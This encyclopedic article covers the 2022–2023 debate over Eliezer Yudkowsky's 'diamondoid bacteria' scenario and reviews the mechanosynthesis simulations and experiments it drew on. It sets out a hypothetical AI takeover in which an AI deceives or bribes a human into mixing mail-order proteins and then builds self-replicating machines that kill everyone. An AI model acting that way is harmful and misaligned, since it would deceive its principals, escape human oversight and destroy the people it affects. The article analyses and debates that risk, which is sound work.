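# The 2022–2023 dispute over "diamondoid bacteria" as a way for AI to kill everyone

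## The scenario and how the dispute unfolded

"Diamondoid bacteria" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for hypothetical machines about as small as bacteria, made of some diamond-like material and able to copy themselves. Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based in Berkeley, California, has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s. In item 2 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", published in June 2022, he used these machines to illustrate how such an AI might kill everyone on Earth. The list gives 43 reasons to expect that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full breadth of human abilities, will end badly. During 2023, a chemistry writer, a computational physicist and many commenters argued about whether anyone could build the machines, how soon, and how much Yudkowsky's case depended on them.

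In the text that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky's scenario begins with an AI that gets access to the internet. It emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. These form a "first-stage nanofactory", which builds the intended machinery, which in turn builds the diamondoid bacteria. The bacteria run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They may join into miniature rockets or jets to ride the jetstream and spread through the atmosphere. They get into people's blood, hide there, and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky writes that losing to such an AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

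Yudkowsky adds little else and gives no chemistry, dimensions or dates, so later readers had to work out for themselves what the machines were.

He meant the scenario to support a much more general claim, that an AI that thinks well enough and has a reasonably wide channel for affecting the world, such as an internet connection, will not find it hard to reach overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. He usually gave nanotechnology as the "concrete example" because other people had already analysed in some detail what it could physically achieve. He also called it a "lower bound", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much. The claim matters to him because, as he argues in the next item on his list, people will not get a second try at making an AI safe if it can go from an internet connection to killing everyone.

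### The ideas behind it

Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974, according to LessWrong's *Nanotechnology*, a reference page on the web forum that hosted much of the dispute. The word now covers a large and well-funded field, whose researchers work with structures between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed a more ambitious approach, known as molecular nanotechnology. Chemists ordinarily mix reactive substances in a liquid or a gas and let the molecules collide at random until enough of the product forms. Drexler's approach would instead work like a factory, using belts, gears and arms of molecular size to carry each reactive molecule to a chosen spot and make it bond there. Advocates call the bond-making step mechanosynthesis, and a machine that could make many different products this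 way a nanofactory. One of the products would be another nanofactory, so a single working example could become a vast number by repeated doubling.

Drexler introduced the idea to the general public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), then developed it technically in his 1991 doctoral thesis, which he expanded into the book *Nanosystems* (1992). In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the physicist who writes as titotal called the thesis an impressive first pass, given the computers of 1991, and said most scientists are extremely sceptical of Drexler's designs for a molecular assembler. Nobody has built an assembler, but Drexler expected engineers to use proteins and other biological parts as a step towards one, and Yudkowsky followed him by having the AI order proteins to be mixed together.

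Grey goo also comes from *Engines of Creation*. As University of Toronto Magazine retells it, Drexler imagined self-copying machines that drew power from the sun, spread on the wind and fed on naturally occurring chemicals until they had eaten every living thing. Michael Crichton based his 2002 novel *Prey* on the idea, and many people in nanotechnology were irritated that it became associated with their whole field. Drexler himself backed away from the scenario in June 2004. In the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that runaway copying faces too many barriers: the chemistry of living things varies too much for one machine to feed on all of it, and engineers can make nanoscale factories that cannot move about or live off natural resources.

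Yudkowsky's item 2 also uses sunlight, wind and raw materials from the surroundings, and one LessWrong commenter described it as just a version of grey goo. But grey goo copies itself without anyone steering it, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario somebody designs the machines to kill, hides them and sets the timer. The reassurance that sensible engineers would never build a free-living replicator therefore does not apply. A replicator that lives on air also would not need to be able to digest both dandelions and lions.

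The scenario involves a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, asks readers to picture the gap between a human and a chimpanzee rather than the one between a professor and a janitor. He argues that human brains have changed little since before farming, yet they took people from bows and arrows to the modern world, so a mind well above that level might change things more than the Industrial Revolution did. To explain how such a mind could arise, he draws on the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested that an AI past some threshold of ability could keep improving itself until it far surpassed human intelligence, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky does not suppose that the AI would hate people, only that it would have no concern for them and would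 have other uses for their atoms.

### Where the scenario came from

Yudkowsky had been telling some version of this story for well over a decade. A 2008 book chapter of his, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", already has five numbered steps, from cracking the protein folding problem, through mail-order proteins and a hired or duped human, to a crude wet system that builds better systems. (The protein folding problem is that of working out, from the sequence of a protein's building blocks, the shape into which it will fold.)

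Yudkowsky repeated the scenario in the *Anti-FAQ*, a long set of questions and answers on whether robots were causing unemployment, which was online by 27 July 2013, when a LessWrong post linked to it. An imaginary questioner asks how poor people will fare once corporations own superintelligences. Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence would look for the fastest route to power in the physical world rather than sit in a basement trading stocks. In this version, it solves protein structure prediction, emails out DNA sequences, and mixes the proteins that come back into an artificial equivalent of a ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It uses this to make second-stage nanotechnology, which makes a third stage, which makes "diamondoid molecular nanotechnology". He stops there because he considers anything more advanced overkill.

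The 2013 version has the diamond-like material and the series of stages, but no bacteria, no feeding on air and no poisoned bloodstreams. Its AI seeks power in general, and killing everyone comes up only afterwards, as a consequence of building the AI badly. The 2022 version drops protein folding from the plan and mentions it only in a sarcastic aside about critics who used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve it. Yudkowsky remarks that he has heard less of this since AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that made accurate prediction of protein shapes routine.

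The idea of replicators that live on air and sunlight has a separate source. In his 2000 paper "Some Limits to Global Ecophagy", the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas considered such replicators, made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. One participant in the later debate credited Yudkowsky with combining these features, then withdrew the claim when someone else cited the paper.

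Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". titotal searched for it and found no matches in Google Scholar and only a handful on the open web, all from Yudkowsky or from people quoting him directly or indirectly. The earliest was a Twitter post of 15 September 2021, about nine months before the list of lethalities. titotal guessed that he had coined it as poetic licence, to make nanobots feel more real. Chemists already used "diamondoid" in a narrower sense, and what Yudkowsky meant by the word became a separate dispute. By 2023 other people were bringing up the phrase. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentioned it among the things that had made AI risk feel unreal to him, and Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the effective altruism movement, cited it as a reason to dismiss the risk, calling it "patently ridiculous".

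Doubts about the physics are nearly as old as the story. In June 2013, a few weeks before that link to the *Anti-FAQ*, a LessWrong user who by their own account had "a little bit" of background in materials science asked whether talk of molecular nanotechnology helped the cause of AI safety. In *For FAI*, leplen (2013) was willing to assume that an AI smarter than humans would be very hard to control, but said that the amount of physics people glossed over when they described the nanomachines set off "every crackpot alarm". The thread drew 118 comments. Most of the critics of 2023 likewise disputed the machines but not the danger of AI.

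### The dispute of 2023

The dispute restarted on 17 April 2023, when the pseudonymous blogger bhauth, who writes about chemistry, biology and engineering, posted "grey goo is unlikely" on LessWrong. bhauth argued against the idea of a self-copying microscopic machine that differs from all known life in some basic way that makes it superior. The post went through the proposed differences, including metal parts, dry interiors, diamond structures and rigid positioning arms, and rejected each. bhauth named no degree or employer in the post, but claimed to be well placed to see solutions to the problems if any existed. As a sample of work, bhauth linked to a carbon dioxide fixation pathway that bhauth had designed and described as more efficient than those in nature. At the end of the post, bhauth wrote that a superintelligent AI might still have plausible ways to take over or to kill most people,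 and that only the worry about grey goo was a waste of time. The post received 123 comments, the top one by Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher.

Eight days later, on 25 April, a user called dankrad posted *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* [sic]. dankrad claimed no special training and took no position on whether non-biological nanobots are possible, leaving that question to bhauth. dankrad argued that even a superintelligence would need rounds of experiments in first-rate laboratories run by people, who would then have years to notice and correct a misaligned AI. dankrad also explained why Yudkowsky's scenario uses nanotechnology. An AI could probably kill most people more easily with a pandemic or a nuclear war, but it would then have nobody to make its chips or supply its power. Self-copying machines would remove that dependence. The post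 drew 13 comments and far less attention than bhauth's. The longest replies came from people who thought dankrad underrated what a superintelligence could work out from existing data.

Yudkowsky spoke at the TED conference in Vancouver that same month. Asked on stage how an AI might kill everyone, he described possibilities ranging from synthetic biology to "covalently bonded equivalents of biology". A covalent bond is a strong chemical bond in which atoms share electrons. He contrasted such machines with ordinary proteins, which fold up and, as he put it, hold together by "static cling". The remark drew little notice at the time.

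On 29 September 2023, titotal published the investigation that gave the dispute its name on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. titotal was the participant most careful about credentials, and wrote as a computational physicist who simulates matter at the nanoscale but is "not specifically an expert" on the topics at hand. Lacking laboratory experience, titotal wrote to Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had led the only experimental team in an earlier project to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. titotal reviewed that project's theoretical and experimental results and concluded that Drexler-style machines would, at the time, make a poor weapon against humanity.

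The first substantial reply arrived within three hours. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who then worked at OpenAI, thanked titotal but said the piece missed the main point. He called Yudkowsky an amateur at nanotechnology and agreed that ordinary human science would probably not develop the technology soon, but he wanted to know what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The two debated until 4 October, exchanging probabilities that both admitted were guesses. Two other commenters had backgrounds closer to the subject. Jessica Wen, who had studied materials science, asked for similar analyses of other AI threat scenarios, and Ben Snodin, who had published a long piece on nanotechnology strategy in 2022, agreed that molecular nanotechnology looks very hard.

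Yudkowsky posted a two-line comment on 8 November. He broadly endorsed a reply in the thread, apparently Kokotajlo's, and said he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build carbon lattices mechanically.

The new wording started a second round of the dispute, angrier than the one in September. On 6 December titotal published "Why Yudkowsky is wrong about 'covalently bonded equivalents of biology'", which criticized the phrase from the TED talk and similar remarks on Twitter. titotal objected that biology is already full of covalent bonds. On a forum that exists to mock LessWrong, titotal advertised the article as being about one of the dumbest claims Yudkowsky had ever made. A critic on the EA Forum replied that the article was inaccurate and attacked positions nobody held. Both sides pointed to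 trained chemists in the comments who agreed with them. LessWrong readers gave the article 35 points, compared with 161 for the September investigation.

Yudkowsky replied at more length this time, defending the comparison between flesh and diamond but giving up one of his phrasings. Someone then asked bhauth to respond, and on 11 December bhauth (2023) did so in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. bhauth began by objecting that "strength" covers several different properties and that a large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some materials made of proteins. The post received 183 points on LessWrong, the highest score in the series.

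Neither bhauth nor Yudkowsky changed position much afterwards. In the forum's annual review of old posts, bhauth reported changing opinion on many things since writing "grey goo is unlikely", but on nothing in that post. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares. A page in its online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. According to that page, the machines that a smarter-than-human AI might design or repurpose at that scale could count as biotechnology, nanotechnology, or something in between.

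## What "diamondoid bacteria" was supposed to mean

Chemists and nanotechnology advocates use "diamondoid" to mean different things, and Yudkowsky eventually gave a definition that matched neither use. The proposed machines would also not be bacteria. The people arguing in 2023 did not all give the terms the same meanings, and how plausible the machines sound depends a good deal on which meanings a reader chooses.

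### "Diamondoid"

In chemistry, "diamondoid" refers to a family of compounds made only of carbon and hydrogen. The smallest is adamantane, whose ten carbon atoms form a closed cage, and larger ones are several of these cages joined together. The carbon atoms in each cage are arranged as they are in diamond, with hydrogen atoms bonded to the outside. According to titotal, scientists have accepted this definition since the 1960s, and most journal papers use it.

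Nanotechnology advocates use "diamondoid" much more broadly. *What is a Nanofactory?*, a web page by the Nanofactory Collaboration, applies the term to pure diamond and to any stiff covalent solid that has a dense three-dimensional network of bonds and resembles diamond in strength, chemical inertness or some other important property. Its examples include carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and sapphire. The Collaboration is a loose network of researchers that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in 2000. Its page contrasts diamondoid materials with the "floppy" molecules of ordinary organic and biological matter, which can contain the same elements, so stiffness is the main criterion.

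Yudkowsky's own definition appeared in passing, in his comment of November 2023: "tightly covalently bonded CHON". CHON stands for carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

Four materials show how far apart the definitions are.

| Material | Chemists | Nanotechnology advocates | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamantane | Yes | Not as a solid | Yes |
| Carbon nanotube | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sapphire | No | Yes | No |
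| Glass shell of a diatom | No | Yes, if read literally | No |

Chemists' standard example of a diamondoid is adamantane, but a lump of it is too soft for a rigid machine part because only weak attractions hold its molecules together. A carbon nanotube is a rolled-up sheet of carbon one atom thick, so it is an odd example of a dense three-dimensional network, but the advocates list it by name. titotal could not find the word "diamondoid" in any leading article on nanotubes. Sapphire, which is crystalline aluminium oxide, fails Yudkowsky's test because it contains aluminium. The Nanofactory Collaboration classes it as an ionic ceramic, not a covalent one, but counts it as diamondoid because it can bond to diamond.

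Diatoms are single-celled algae that build shells of silica, the main ingredient of glass. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that glass seems to be diamondoid under a literal reading of the advocates' definition, in which case microbes with diamondoid cell walls already exist. Glass is much less stiff than diamond, but the definition sets no minimum stiffness, and a material can qualify by resembling diamond in chemical inertness instead of strength.

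Yudkowsky's definition excludes diatom shells but does not clearly exclude ordinary living tissue. Proteins and wood also consist largely of covalently bonded carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Only the word "tightly" excludes them, and he did not say how tight the bonding had to be. He most likely meant the advocates' stiff, densely connected solids, limited to elements found in air. Another commenter traced his use of "diamondoid" on LessWrong back about sixteen years, to a post unrelated to AI killing people, so he probably took the word from the nanotechnology literature.

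### "Bacteria"

A bacterium is a single living cell that reproduces by splitting in two. titotal doubted that the machines would fit this description unless one "really stretched" terms such as "single-celled", but thought future nanotechnology might somewhat resemble bacteria, because bacteria are impressive micro-machines. Bacteria also show that an object about a thousandth of a millimetre across can copy itself.

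The word "bacteria" also changes the design. The Nanofactory Collaboration imagined an appliance that might fit on a desk, take in natural gas, propane or acetylene, and need electrical power and cooling. It would manufacture products such as the microbivore, a proposed medical robot about the size of a bacterium that would clear infections from the body. The factory could make another factory, but the robots would not replicate. Yudkowsky's machines would replicate by themselves in the open air, so each one would have to contain a complete factory and its power supply. That would make them much harder to build than a microbivore, even if both were made of the same material.

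Some readers took the whole phrase less literally. One LessWrong commenter read "diamondoid bacteria" as shorthand for combining the capabilities of evolution, which has produced things engineers have not, such as mitochondria and venom, with those of human engineering, which has given us aeroplanes and integrated circuits. Engineers might rewrite a microbe's DNA, or write new DNA from scratch, to make organisms that evolution could never produce. Such a cell might use diamond or carbon nanotubes, which currently only factories can make in quantity.

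On this reading, the question is how far biotechnology can go, so failed attempts to build diamond atom by atom have little bearing on it. Diatoms already make glass, so a cell that incorporates some other hard material does not sound outlandish. But adding a few nanotubes to a bacterium would not necessarily let it live on air or make it harder for the immune system to destroy.

It also would not count as a nanobot in *grey goo is unlikely*, where bhauth uses that word only for machines that work in some fundamentally different way from all life. Someone could accept every argument in the post and still expect engineered microbes to become very dangerous.

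Yudkowsky seems to have meant something closer to what bhauth was attacking. At TED in April 2023, he first mentioned synthetic biology and "synthetic cyborgs", then asked whether an AI could "blow straight past that" to covalently bonded equivalents of biology. The hybrid organisms the LessWrong commenter had in mind belong to the cyborg stage, which Yudkowsky thought an AI might skip.

Estimates varied greatly with the choice of material. In the September thread, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that a general-purpose, self-copying nanofactory made of diamondoid is possible in principle, while titotal gave between 0 and 10%. Once they allowed any material, Kokotajlo went up to 95% and titotal to more than 95%. Their criteria differed somewhat, since Kokotajlo required something dramatically more impressive and programmable than ordinary life, and titotal only something self-replicating and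 more impressive than bacteria and viruses. Even so, most of their disagreement about what physics permits disappeared when they dropped the word "diamondoid". Neither defined the word in that exchange, so part of the original gap may have come from different understandings of it.

A commenter called Muireall pointed out that much of the claimed advantage of diamondoid machines comes from their stiffness, which is supposed to let them work predictably, with every atom in its place. Designers who allow any material and give up that stiffness are likely to end up with something much closer to a living cell, in which molecules drift about, each step succeeds only some of the time, and a lot of machinery is needed for repair and recycling.

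### The argument over the phrase

titotal called inventing new terms "an extremely unwise move". "Diamondoid bacteria" sounds technical enough that many people would assume a nanotechnology expert had come up with it. If they then searched for it and found nothing, they would conclude that the speaker was making things up. At least one reader had reacted in roughly this way: Marcel D wrote that he had "long loathed" the term, ever since realising that Yudkowsky "just made it up".

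Andrew Clough, another commenter, thought titotal was fixating on a word. Words often mean one thing to specialists and another to everyone else. Physicists distinguish speed from velocity and most people don't, and astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal, including carbon. Clough argued that in ordinary English anyone can add "-oid" to a noun to describe something similar but not the same, so a bean bag might be a "chairoid". He agreed that writers who know a word clashes with a technical term should use another if it works as well, but he did not consider failing to do so a very bad mistake.

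titotal answered that Clough had missed the complaint. There would have been nothing wrong with inventing a new word for a wide class of structures, but "diamondoid" already had an accepted scientific meaning, and using it for something else was "sloppy and confusing". Clough was unmoved. He guessed that perhaps 100,000 people knew the chemists' meaning, and thought it useless to try to police everyone else.

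Clough is right that a casual reader would take "diamondoid" to mean "diamond-like" and be roughly correct. A chemist or materials scientist is more likely to look the word up and find adamantane, and Yudkowsky had good reason to want such people to take the scenario seriously. But Freitas, Merkle and other advocates had already been using the word broadly for years, as titotal's own post explained. Yudkowsky added "bacteria", and titotal's original warning about searching for a phrase and finding nothing applies to that combination.

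### How outsiders heard it

titotal quoted two people from outside the nanotechnology argument, Joe Carlsmith and Émile Torres, who had reacted to the phrase in very different ways.

Carlsmith mentioned diamondoid bacteria in a May 2023 essay about why AI risk had long failed to frighten him, even though he found the arguments strong enough to take seriously. He pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, and sores and hazmat suits for engineered diseases, but for AI he could only come up with "um … nano-bots", which he was not good at imagining. Late one night at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford where he worked for a time, he asked a passer-by in the kitchen how to picture an AI killing everyone. The passer-by answered "whirling knives". Carlsmith lists diamondoid bacteria alongside the knives as images that did not move him.

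Carlsmith used to think that his gut feeling might be informative. By 2023 he trusted it less, because gut feelings are unreliable about things that are unfamiliar and still in the future. He quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who compares calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. titotal guessed that Yudkowsky coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to make the danger vivid. Carlsmith's essay suggests that it was a poor way to do so, though he was not judging whether anyone could build the machines.

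Torres called the idea "patently ridiculous" in a passage that titotal quoted, and argued the point at greater length in a 2023 Truthdig article, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* In the article, Torres quotes Yudkowsky's description of the "tiny diamondoid bacteria" and asks whether it makes sense or sounds like "utter madness". Torres argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody has given a plausible account of how an AI could kill every human being.

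Torres expects two replies. The first is that a superintelligence could invent technology that looks like magic to us. Torres answers that once magic is allowed, anything might happen, including our survival, so there is nothing left to discuss. The second is that human extinction would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it deserves attention. Torres answers that, by the same reasoning, a warning that your next sneeze will blow up the universe should stop you from ever sneezing.

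These are reasonable objections to someone who offers only a frightening story. But the Truthdig article contains no chemistry and doesn't discuss the technical work on molecular nanotechnology, good or bad. Torres treats the strangeness of the machines as a reason to doubt them. Torres had earlier taken the general danger more seriously. Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* describes an August 2022 Washington Post article in which Torres argued that an artificial superintelligence could cause our extinction. In the 2023 article, Torres recalled finding such arguments somewhat convincing "not that long ago", before a recent change of mind.

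### "Covalently bonded" bacteria

Yudkowsky began changing his wording months before he announced the change on 8 November 2023. He used wording similar to the new version at TED in April, and titotal noted in September that he seemed to have stopped saying "diamondoid bacteria".

Yudkowsky's comment opens with "I broadly endorse this reply" but does not name the reply. Kokotajlo's opening comment fits best because, like Yudkowsky's, it treats diamond as only one of many possible materials. Kokotajlo doubted that ordinary human science would develop diamondoid technology soon. He also gave diamondoid only about a 5% chance of being the material an AI would end up using, since something merely good enough would probably take far less research than the theoretical best. If this was the comment Yudkowsky meant, he was accepting quite a lot of titotal's case, although "broadly" leaves open how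 much.

He conceded less in his own words. He acknowledged that nobody currently knows how to use mechanosynthesis to build "tetrahedral carbon lattices", in which each carbon atom bonds to four neighbours, as in diamond. He wrote that this lack made people "panic", as if the problem were their reaction. He did not say that it made the machines less likely, and he withdrew nothing else from the scenario.

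The new wording did weaken his position in one way. He had been relying on other people's analysis of nanotechnology, and the Nanofactory Collaboration, for one, had focused on carbon frameworks. The further he moved from diamond, the less that work supported him.

titotal thought the new term was "actually significantly worse". Every living bacterium is full of covalent bonds, so the phrase did not single out the new machines, and nobody could search for research on them. titotal guessed that Yudkowsky meant machines with covalent bonds in places where bacteria rely on weaker forces. titotal also corrected his chemistry, but made a slip in doing so, by writing that adamantane and its relatives "are not tetrahedral". Their carbon atoms do have the same four-way arrangement of bonds as those in diamond, which is why chemists call the family diamondoid.

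Another commenter, evidently Kokotajlo, asked whether it would help if Yudkowsky "just said" that an AI would build "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing". titotal replied that this would be vastly preferable, since it would convey what Yudkowsky believed without misleading scientific terms. The two agreed that they had more or less settled the terminology, and went back to arguing about whether a million superintelligences could build such a thing in a year.

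## Attempts to build diamond by placing carbon atoms

A diamond nanofactory would have to repeat one small operation many times. A tool tip would carry two carbon atoms to a bare diamond surface, press them against it until they bond, and pull away without them. Another tip would add two more atoms next to those, building the crystal according to a plan. This is the simplest form of mechanosynthesis. Its designers usually assume a vacuum, so that nothing else can react with the tip first.

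The hard part of placing an atom is releasing it. The tip can't grip a single atom by friction, as a hand grips a brick, so it has to hold the atom with chemical bonds and then break them. titotal compared this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away. The method works only if the atom's bonds to the tip break before its bonds to the surface.

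Drexler described the general scheme in 1992, and ten years later Merkle and Freitas designed a tip for it. They started with triadamantane, a molecule made of three of the cages that chemists call diamondoid, and replaced two of its carbon atoms with silicon or germanium. The tip carries two carbon atoms, joined by a triple bond and attached to the two replacement atoms. Carbon usually bonds less strongly to silicon or germanium than to other carbon, so when the tip pulls back, its bonds to the carbon pair should break before the pair's new bonds to the diamond.

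### Whether the tip lets go

titotal examined this idea through one paper, "Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part II". The publication list of the Nanofactory Collaboration credits it to David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle, and dates it to March 2004. Freitas also put a study with the same subtitle, and evidently the same text, into a patent, Zyvex Labs' *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, which gives the exact figures.

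Mann and his co-authors used density functional theory, an approximate way to calculate the energy of a group of atoms from quantum mechanics. They modelled the diamond surface as a slab of 200 atoms and calculated the energy, in electronvolts (eV), at each stage of lowering the tip to the surface and drawing it back. Breaking an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms takes 3 to 4 eV, while the heat available to a single atom at room temperature is a few hundredths of an eV.

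| | Rounded figure in the 2023 post | Silicon tip | Germanium tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy released on contact | About 3 eV | 3.53 eV | 3.69 eV |
| Energy needed to pull away and leave the carbon pair | About 5 eV | At least 5.38 eV | At least 4.35 eV |
| Energy needed to pull away with the carbon pair | Less than leaving it | At least 3.53 eV | At least 3.69 eV |
| Simulated runs that left the pair on the diamond | Silicon none, germanium 1 in 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

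titotal's figures hold up, though 5 eV fits the silicon tip better than the germanium one. The cost of leaving the pair behind has two parts. The tip must first recover the energy it released on contact, and the transfer as a whole then costs a further 1.85 eV with silicon or 0.66 eV with germanium.

A microscope can supply that much energy by pulling. But the pull strains the bonds on both sides of the carbon pair, or dimer, and it takes less energy for the tip to take the dimer back than to leave it behind. Mann and his co-authors had not expected this. They concluded that their tips would be "more efficient at removing dimers than depositing them".

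The researchers then simulated the atoms in motion, with five runs for each tip. The silicon tip failed every time and the germanium tip succeeded once, which they took to mean a success rate of about 20%. Five runs cannot support such a precise figure, because one success in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Each run lasted only a trillionth of a second. A tip that moves even one atom's width in that time is travelling at hundreds of metres per second, far faster than any microscope tip.

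The team explained the one success by noting that the extra energy needed to deposit the pair, about 1 eV, was small compared with the roughly 17 eV inside the simulated system. titotal wrote that a reviewer should have asked where the 17 eV came from. It is about the heat energy of 220 atoms at room temperature, which fits a model of this size. But that heat is spread over all the atoms, and very little of it is available to help deposit one carbon pair, so the explanation is weak even if the number is right.

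titotal also reported that the tips would spoil one another. Two loaded tips that meet end to end can fuse, and doing so releases energy. titotal left out a calculated barrier of nearly 2 eV, which would normally keep them from fusing at room temperature, though Mann and his co-authors warned that their method overestimates such barriers. Hydrogen is a more definite problem. A loaded germanium tip can pull two hydrogen atoms off a neighbouring tip over a barrier of only 0.48 eV, which is low enough to cross at room temperature. Engineers could avoid both problems by holding the tips apart, as titotal acknowledged.

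Freitas calculated in the patent that a loaded germanium tip would bond readily to oxygen and even to nitrogen, which is normally unreactive. To keep a tip usable for about 17 minutes, the surrounding nitrogen would have to be some fifty billion times thinner than it is in the atmosphere. By the same formula, a tip in ordinary air would last a few hundred-millionths of a second. A machine of this kind that took its raw materials from the air would therefore have to build inside a sealed vacuum chamber.

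Placing the carbon accurately is also difficult. At room temperature, heat can move the carbon pair on a germanium tip up to about 46 picometres (trillionths of a metre) from its resting place. A second pair, placed beside one already on the diamond, can end up in the wrong position if it lands about 54 picometres off. Mann and his co-authors called this accuracy "only marginally adequate". According to calculations in the patent, a lone pair slides into the right position almost by itself, but a second pair can settle in 19 wrong positions, five of which it cannot leave at room temperature. For three pairs, the number of wrong positions rises to 35, ten of which are deep traps.

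A used tip also needs a new pair of carbon atoms. The plan was to expose empty tips to acetylene gas and then remove the two hydrogen atoms from each attached molecule. At room temperature, the gas attaches so slowly that a one-litre container would have to hold about two quadrillion germanium tips for one to be recharged each second. At 600 kelvin (about 330 °C), 420 tips would be enough.

### The later simulations

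*Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, published in February 2006, reported a much better result. Peng, Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues again simulated moving atoms, but this time moved the tip in steps. The germanium tip now worked at temperatures up to 300 kelvin (room temperature). The silicon tip was uncontrollable at that temperature but workable at 80 kelvin, and a tin tip deposited its pair of carbon atoms reliably but deformed afterwards. The team also simulated placing a second pair near the first and fitting a third into the gap between them. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the work took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, about twice as much as the 2004 study.

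titotal thought it "very weird and unlikely" that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time, but admitted to not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force to judge the claim. A LessWrong commenter suggested two explanations. The first study had probably neglected vibrational energy, which a simulation of moving atoms includes automatically. And the arrangement with more energy might still have the lower free energy, the quantity that decides which state wins when atoms are in thermal motion. Free energy favours states that the atoms can occupy in many different ways.

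Neither explanation is convincing. The 2004 team had already simulated moving atoms, and those simulations produced the one success in five. For free energy to overcome a deficit of 0.66 eV at room temperature, the deposited state would need roughly a hundred billion times as many arrangements as the alternative, which is hard to believe when two atoms have merely moved from one stiff solid to another. The advantage would also shrink at lower temperatures, yet the silicon tip worked better at 80 kelvin than at 300.

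A more likely explanation is that the final energies do not determine the outcome. When someone pulls on a chain, the link that fails first under tension breaks, whichever final state has the lowest energy. Mann and his co-authors had allowed for this when they wrote that deposition might still happen for kinetic reasons. A slower, stepwise pull could therefore give a different result from a violent one. So titotal's objection was not enough to dismiss the 2006 result, although this doesn't prove that the result was right.

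The Nanofactory Collaboration continued its design work, all of which was theoretical. *Horizontal Ge-Substituted Polymantane-Based C2 Dimer Placement Tooltip Motifs for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2006) describes a family of 24 germanium tips that should be stable in a vacuum and usable at room temperature. According to the Collaboration, by September 2007 its researchers had worked out 65 reaction sequences and nine tips for making diamond, graphene and the tips themselves, and had calculated the plausible side reactions.

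### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty, who later tried the experiment, began as a critic. In late 2004 he wrote an eight-page letter to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that promoted discussion of Drexler's ideas. Moriarty's group had spent years pushing single molecules around on surfaces. He told Phoenix that even the most basic reaction in the Mann paper was "practically near-impossible". The step that removes hydrogen required using one tool to locate the other, and he asked how an experimenter could do that. He had also lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip.

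Part of the argument was about how to hold the tip, which is made of a few dozen atoms and needs a larger handle. Freitas proposed growing a diamond crystal around it from hot gas. In *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones judged that the crystal would probably not grow into the necessary pyramid shape. Phoenix replied that one could instead lower a broken microscope tip onto the tip molecule and let the two bond. Moriarty pointed out that Freitas himself had called the resulting tool inferior because nobody could control how the molecule attached.

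Jones thought this exchange was typical. He argued that when one design fails, Drexler's followers propose another, but every material and method they discard takes them further from a machine that can build almost anything. One reader objected that Moriarty was judging designs for a mature technology by the tips available in 2004. This objection fairly defends the finished designs, but it does not explain how anyone would make the first tool.

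Moriarty and Phoenix exchanged 56 pages of letters, which Soft Machines published in January 2005. In the comments, Moriarty wrote that a 20% success rate in a simulation "does not bode well for an experiment". He also warned that one successful cycle of mechanosynthesis would not "open the flood gates" to molecular manufacturing. He still admired Freitas for proposing something specific enough to criticise, and the two agreed to work together. Moriarty said that working with Freitas did not mean he endorsed the larger vision, and that the debate had made him a firmer critic of it.

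The experiments began in October 2008 with a five-year, $3 million grant from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Moriarty's team first needed to see individual atoms on diamond with an atomic force microscope, which senses a surface through the forces on a sharp tip. After ten months they had only a few poorly resolved images, so they gave up on diamond.

Moriarty told titotal that the team had trouble repairing its microscope tip and preparing the diamond. A tip sometimes loses the arrangement of atoms at its end that makes it sharp. On silicon, an experimenter can restore it by applying a voltage pulse or pushing the tip gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back, which was slow. An experimenter can produce large flat terraces on a silicon crystal by heating it to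 about 1,200 °C with an electric current and letting it cool, but diamond needs much more work.

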